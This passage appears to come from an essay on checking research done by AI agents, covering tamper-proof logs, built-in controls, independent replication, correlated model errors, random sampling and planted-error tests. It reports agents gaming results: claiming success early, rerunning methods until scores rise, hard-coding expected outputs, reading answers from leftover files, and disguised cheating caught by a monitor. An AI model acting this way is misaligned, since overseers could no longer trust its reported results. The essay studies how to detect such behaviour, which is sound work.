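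Software for AI evaluations already does part of the logging. The August team ran its Petri audits on Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework that saves a log of each run. If laboratories used a common format, an outsider could open any company's evaluation in the same way. There is little evidence on whether common logs reduce false claims, and an agent's choice of which evaluation to report would still need a separate record.

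### An audit that nobody could audit

In October 2026 an anonymous author published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, an AI audit of 138 papers by two economists known for their work on inequality and taxing the rich. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper without seeing the other's work. A third agent tried to refute each criticism, discarded the ones it refuted, looked for problems both had missed, and graded the rest. The published audit lists 2,035 problems, including 147 serious enough to change a headline number. Of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction, 97 percent made the papers' claims look stronger than they should.

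In a blog post, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Cowen (2026) called a survey of the two economists' work "extensive and thorough" and wanted a "radical revaluation" of that work. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) reports that Zucman called this a hit job and replied that his code and data were public and that other researchers had examined them for years. Kelkar, a colleague of both economists at Berkeley, points out that the auditor shared neither code nor data. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about AI replication in general, argued that replications must themselves be replicable and that the omission was "enough to ignore the exercise".

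Pielke's verdict is a little too strong, because a reader can check some of the criticisms by hand. For example, according to the audit, the paper's estimate of the revenue from a proposed British wealth tax would be about £8 billion instead of £10 billion if it had used the figures in a study it cites. Anyone with both documents can work this out. But checking all 2,035 problems at half an hour each would take about 1,000 hours.

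Readers cannot check the totals that made the audit news, because the numbers cannot be rebuilt from public files. The audit criticized one paper for the same problem. The 97 percent comes from 703 errors in one direction and 19 in the other. The economists may have consistently leaned toward their conclusions, but the auditor's instructions may also have told the agents to look for exaggeration, or the third agent may have discarded more objections that pointed the other way. The prompts, the two original lists of criticisms and the list of discarded ones would help settle the question.

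The same autumn, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a comparable exercise on 4,452 sets of published code and data in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Schwartz worked on it as a contractor for Anthropic, which is some reason for caution, but the workflow is open source, so a reader can run it on one article and check whether the flag is fair. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) go further in *Verifying the Verifiers* and measure how often AI checkers find errors.

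If a company reports that its agents audited a new model and found no sign of scheming, but doesn't publish the transcripts, readers can't trace the result, just as they couldn't with the anonymous audit. If the company has good reasons to keep the transcripts private, it could give an outside evaluator the full record and let the evaluator publish what it was able to trace.

### What records cost and what they can't fix

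Computers can produce most of a record with little extra work, but people still have to read it. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 267 hours to read the August study's 1,601 mini-papers. A team would probably read the ones behind its main results and a random sample of the rest. If nobody opens the list of runs in the sycophancy study, the seventh model stays as hidden as if the agent had deleted it.

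The record also has to come from a source the agent can't edit. Waks and Glocker state that their whole scheme assumes this. An agent that writes its own log can produce a complete, tidy log that is false. The training software or the scoring program should write the entries instead, under an account the agent doesn't control. The August study kept its hidden data under such an account.

Evidence that fixed plans improve human research is mixed. Psychologists often preregister a study by filing the plan publicly before collecting data. Conway (2026), in *I've Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration*, cites an analysis that compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones and found no improvement in scientific reporting. After reading the evidence his critics sent him, he changed his mind only slightly. But he firmly opposes preregistration, and the researchers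 in the comparison could depart from their plans freely. Software that refuses to score unapproved code is stricter, but nobody has shown that it leads to better conclusions.

A frozen plan can also preserve a mistake, so the researcher should be free to change her definition of sycophancy when she finds answers that it doesn't cover. The record then needs the old and new definitions, the date of the change and what she had seen by then. She also has to regrade every model's answers under the new definition, including those of the control group. An agent working under a contract might instead propose narrow studies that are easy to complete as planned. Waks and Glocker raise this risk themselves and suggest holding the task and the required claim fixed so that an agent gains nothing by shrinking them.

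A complete record also does not make a badly chosen measure valid. A person could trace the 22 percent from the sentence in the report back to the seed of the training run, find every step correct, and still have to judge whether trivia questions were a sensible choice.

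## Tests, planted errors and independent replication

With a complete record, the sycophancy researcher can trace one number in half an hour, but she can't do that for every result her agents produce. She can save time by designing the experiment so that a wrong result is likely to contradict something she already knows. She can also have other agents repeat the study, and use her own time to estimate how many errors still get through.

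### Checks built into the experiment

The table lists six checks, from weakest to strongest. Stronger checks test more of the claim, but weaker ones take less time and catch the most ordinary bugs.

| Check | In the sycophancy study | What it exposes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | A scripted "model" that always gives in must score 100 percent, and one that never does must score 0 | Bugs in the grader and the counting script | Cases the scripts don't include, such as polite disagreement |
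| A control that should show no effect | Two groups get identical training, so their rates should match | Accidental differences in how the agent trains or tests the groups | Faults that affect both groups equally |
| Repeated random seeds | Three models per group | A gap that came from one lucky run | Mistakes that every run repeats |
| Held-out test | New questions that the agent has never seen | Leaked test questions, and methods fitted to the test | A flaw that the new questions share |
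| Larger model | The same training on a model four times the size | Methods that exploit a quirk of the small model | A poor measure |
| Different measure | Feedback on essays, with and without a claim that the user wrote them | A score that improves while the behavior doesn't | A misconception behind both measures |

Agents often skip the easiest of these checks. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce published machine learning papers. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to implement the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

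Automatic checks also miss errors that are repeated consistently across a report and its records. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a program compare the numbers in a report with the results file and the run log. It flagged all 49 reports in which these disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three. A language model from a different company than the model that wrote the work flagged 23 of those 25, and 21 of its objections were sound.

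Repeated seeds help only if the agent reports all of them. Suppose models with identical training differ by a standard deviation of 5 points. With one model per group, the uncertainty in the gap between groups is about 7 points, so the drop from 38 to 22 percent is a little more than twice that. With three models per group, the drop is nearly four times the uncertainty. An agent loses this advantage if it keeps rerunning its best method until the score rises, as some agents did in the August study of ten alignment failures. The researcher can correct most of the resulting bias by retraining the winning method with new seeds and reporting only the new scores.

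In the August study, Chen and colleagues combined held-out tests, larger models and a different measure. The held-out benchmark for sycophancy came from a separate dataset in which users push back over several turns. The one for power seeking used unseen games from the benchmark the agents were optimizing. This is a weaker test because any fault in how that benchmark scores power seeking would affect both sets of games.

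A held-out test also loses some of its value once researchers use it to choose a winner. Chen and colleagues compared the leading methods and picked the one with the highest held-out score for testing on larger models and in Petri audits. They therefore treated the held-out benchmark as part of the selection and used Petri, which had played no part in it, as the final test. That test wasn't fully independent either, because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the audits. A blind spot shared by Claude models could have gone undetected in every check.

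### Having other agents repeat the study

A second agent can rerun the original code or write new code from the study's description without seeing the original. In either case, an agent built on a different developer's model is less likely to repeat the first agent's habits.

Agents are now very good at rerunning code. In *CORE* (2024), Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues reported that their best agent succeeded on 22.2 percent of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues reported that the best of the newer agents succeeded on all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and the next four succeeded on 38 each.

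Once agents could finish the tasks, Nadgir and colleagues found and corrected errors in 15 of them and shortcuts in 20, such as reading the answer from a file the authors had left behind. The sycophancy researcher should therefore remove the original graded answers and the report before asking another agent to rerun her study.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested how much agents help people with this work, using 20 machine learning and social science papers. People with an agent took less than half as long as people working alone. The true time saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the solo attempts hit the three-hour limit before finishing.

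Agents do much worse when researchers release less of their work. For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and specified one central result to reproduce from each, and how closely the agent had to match it. With the code, data and trained model available, the best agent reproduced 41 percent of the results. The best rate fell to 27 percent when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15 percent when it had to write the code from the paper. Failed attempts used 29 percent of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up or claimed success early. The four models tested were not among the strongest available, which would probably do better. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, Claude Code reproduced 20 of 33 computational papers in biomedicine.

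Training can improve this skill. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed a figure from each of a set of well-known papers and gave agents an hour to recreate it by experiment. A small model trained on such tasks, with GPT-5.5 writing its code, did better than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 alone on 73 percent of the machine learning tasks and 60 percent of the tasks from other sciences. GPT-5.5 also judged the results, but human experts agreed with its preference in the cases they ranked. The trained model was more likely to build the mechanism the paper described and less likely to hard-code the expected output.

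These success rates affect how strongly a failed replication suggests an error. Suppose nine in ten of the researcher's results are right, and an agent reproduces 40 percent of the right ones and 2 percent of the wrong ones. A successful replication raises the chance that a result is right from 90 to over 99 percent, but a failed one lowers it only to 85 percent. If the agent instead reproduces 95 percent of the right results, a failure lowers the chance to 31 percent. Replications of her own study should be closer to the second case, because she can give the agent complete code, data and settings. She can estimate the agent's success rate by having it reproduce a few studies she has already checked.

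Replications can also contradict each other. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day challenge run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Participants had coding agents test the claims of 2,226 conference papers, and they fully reproduced 266 of the papers. Agents found real mistakes, including a flawed theorem, and some authors have begun making corrections. But separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and human reviewers found that some of the claimed refutations were wrong.

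### What agreement between agents proves

How much confidence the repeated replications proposed in *Alignment is not solved* would add depends on whether they could all make the same mistake.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently by repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote the same program from one specification. The new experiment used 48 programs written by agents from several companies in three programming languages. All 48 had passed a screen of 200 test cases before the researchers ran each one on a million inputs. If the programs failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429.

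Many of the shared failures came from the same mistake. The specification called for the smallest circle containing three points, but several agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems. The human programmers in 1986 had also made overlapping mistakes, so the problem lies partly in the specifications.

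Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped them in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group of three on 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that several shared. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers twelve models and 224 programming problems, likewise finds that correlated failures limit the gains from voting.

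Models also make correlated errors outside programming. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, possibly because the models had learned from much of the same text. By the formula used for the nine AI judges, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors, so using better models may not solve the problem.

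In the sycophancy study, five agents might each rewrite the grader from the researcher's description and all count "You make a good point, but it was 1969" as agreement. She could conclude from their matching rates that the 22 percent follows from her description and not from a stray bug, but she still wouldn't know whether the description defines sycophancy correctly. If such shared misreadings let agents reproduce half of the wrong results, a successful replication by the more reliable agent would raise her confidence only from 90 to 94 percent.

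Disagreement between agents is often more useful to a researcher than agreement. If four agents get 22 percent and the fifth gets 30, she can compare the answers they labeled differently and may find an ambiguity in her own instructions. That might take an hour, and without the fifth agent she wouldn't have known where to look.

### How much a random sample can establish

The researcher can't check every result herself, but checking a random sample gives her an upper limit on the share that are flawed. She can use the same rule of three that sets how many clean results she needs before trusting an agent. If 30 randomly chosen results contain no flaw, she can be 95 percent confident that the flaw rate is below about 3/30, or 10 percent. If one of the 30 is flawed, the limit rises to about 15 percent. The rule works because, when a fraction *q* of results are flawed, the chance that *n* random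 results are all sound is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 30 results, that chance falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 0.095. A limit of 1 percent requires about 300 clean results, which would take more than two years of full-time work to check at 15 hours each.

The calculation assumes that her check finds every flaw. If it finds only 70 percent of them, she can conclude from 30 clean results only that the true flaw rate is below about 14 percent. The sample also has to be random. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the agent output they had checked, but they don't describe it as a random sample. Even if they had fully checked ten of the 53 papers and proposals at random, up to about a quarter of the whole set could still have been flawed.

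Asking agents which results they are least sure of may not reveal which ones are wrong. Nadgir and colleagues had agents report their confidence after each CORE-Bench task. The agents succeeded 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32 percent, and their confidence separated successes from failures no better than guessing.

Sampling is enough for pilot studies and for ideas that other experiments will test again. It isn't enough for a result that will decide something, such as whether to change a product or release a model, because a low flaw rate across a thousand results doesn't make one particular result correct. Results that lead to decisions also tend to be impressive, and impressive results are more likely to be flawed because a leaked test set or a broken grader can produce a very large effect. Suppose 30 of 1,000 results are flawed, and 30 percent of the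 flawed results look impressive, compared with 1 percent of the sound ones. About ten of the impressive results would then be sound and nine would be flawed. A random sample of 30 from the full thousand would contain no flaws 40 percent of the time, so the researcher could correctly conclude that few of the thousand are flawed while acting on a group in which nearly half are. She needs to check all 19 impressive results fully, which means rewriting the study for those with the highest stakes.

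### Estimating missed errors by planting some

A researcher can estimate how many flaws her reviewers miss by asking a colleague to plant some. The colleague copies several agent-run studies and inserts 20 faults, such as test questions that also appear in the training data, or a half-trained model in place of a finished one. The reviewers don't know which faults are planted. If they find 14 of the 20, they detect about 70 percent of flaws. If they also find 21 real flaws, the studies probably contain about 21/0.7 = 30, so about 9 remain undetected. The colleague keeps a list of the planted faults and removes them all before anyone uses the studies.

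The estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 planted faults. Finding 14 of them is consistent with a true detection rate of about 48 to 85 percent, which would leave between 4 and 23 real flaws undiscovered.

The method also assumes that planted and real flaws are equally hard to find, which evidence suggests is often untrue. When Waks and Glocker had 18 models review study packages, nearly all of them noticed contradictions and almost none noticed missing items. Suppose a set of studies contains 20 real contradictions and 20 real omissions, and the colleague plants only contradictions. Reviewers who performed like those models would find about 94 percent of the planted flaws and 21 of the 40 real ones. They would conclude that one real flaw remained when there were 19.

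In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the testers reversed the effect of one factor in each of eight medical prediction models, so that, for example, older age lowered the predicted risk of death. A language model that could only query the prediction models found seven of the eight reversals in all three of its runs and missed the other, which changed predictions the least, in every run. An average detection rate of 88 percent would therefore be inaccurate for every one of the eight flaws.

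Some planted flaws may also not be real flaws. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published papers and had a language model insert one methodological flaw into each, typically changing 2 percent of the text. Graduate-level reviewers checked a sample and estimated that 86 percent of the 1,858 pairs of original and altered designs were valid. If the same share held for the colleague's 20 planted faults, about three wouldn't be real. Finding 14 of the remaining 17 would mean a detection rate of 82 percent, and the estimate of real flaws would fall from 30 to about 26.

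*Tampered ML*, from Anthropic and its fellowship program, is one of the few cases in which safety researchers have measured detection this way. Models had to choose the sounder design in each pair, with the pair shown in both orders. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The set excludes pairs that some models had found easy, so the figure probably understates how often Opus 5 would spot an ordinary flaw. But real reviewers have a harder job because they don't get a sound version to compare with. Flawed designs that sounded more specific or more conventional often misled models, and an agent's polished report could mislead them in the same way. No safety team appears to have published a comparable figure for its human reviewers.

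Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many flaws they missed without planting any. If one finds *A* flaws, the other finds *B*, and both find *C* of the same ones, the total is roughly *A* × *B* / *C*. Dong's experiments can be used to test this formula because they included 140 datasets with known faults. An automatic validator flagged 92 of them and a language model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so both flagged 45. The formula gives 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133, close to the true 140. It worked because the validator and the model looked for faults in different ways. Two copies of one model might flag the same 65 datasets, and the formula would then give 65, less than half the true number.

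The sycophancy researcher could also test her AI reviewers with planted errors. Suppose the August study had included 20 disguised cheating attempts planted by its researchers, and its monitor had caught 14. The 39 cases that the monitor confirmed would then suggest about 56 in all, or 3.5 percent of the methods. The agents' own attempts might be better disguised than the planted ones, in which case the true number would be higher.
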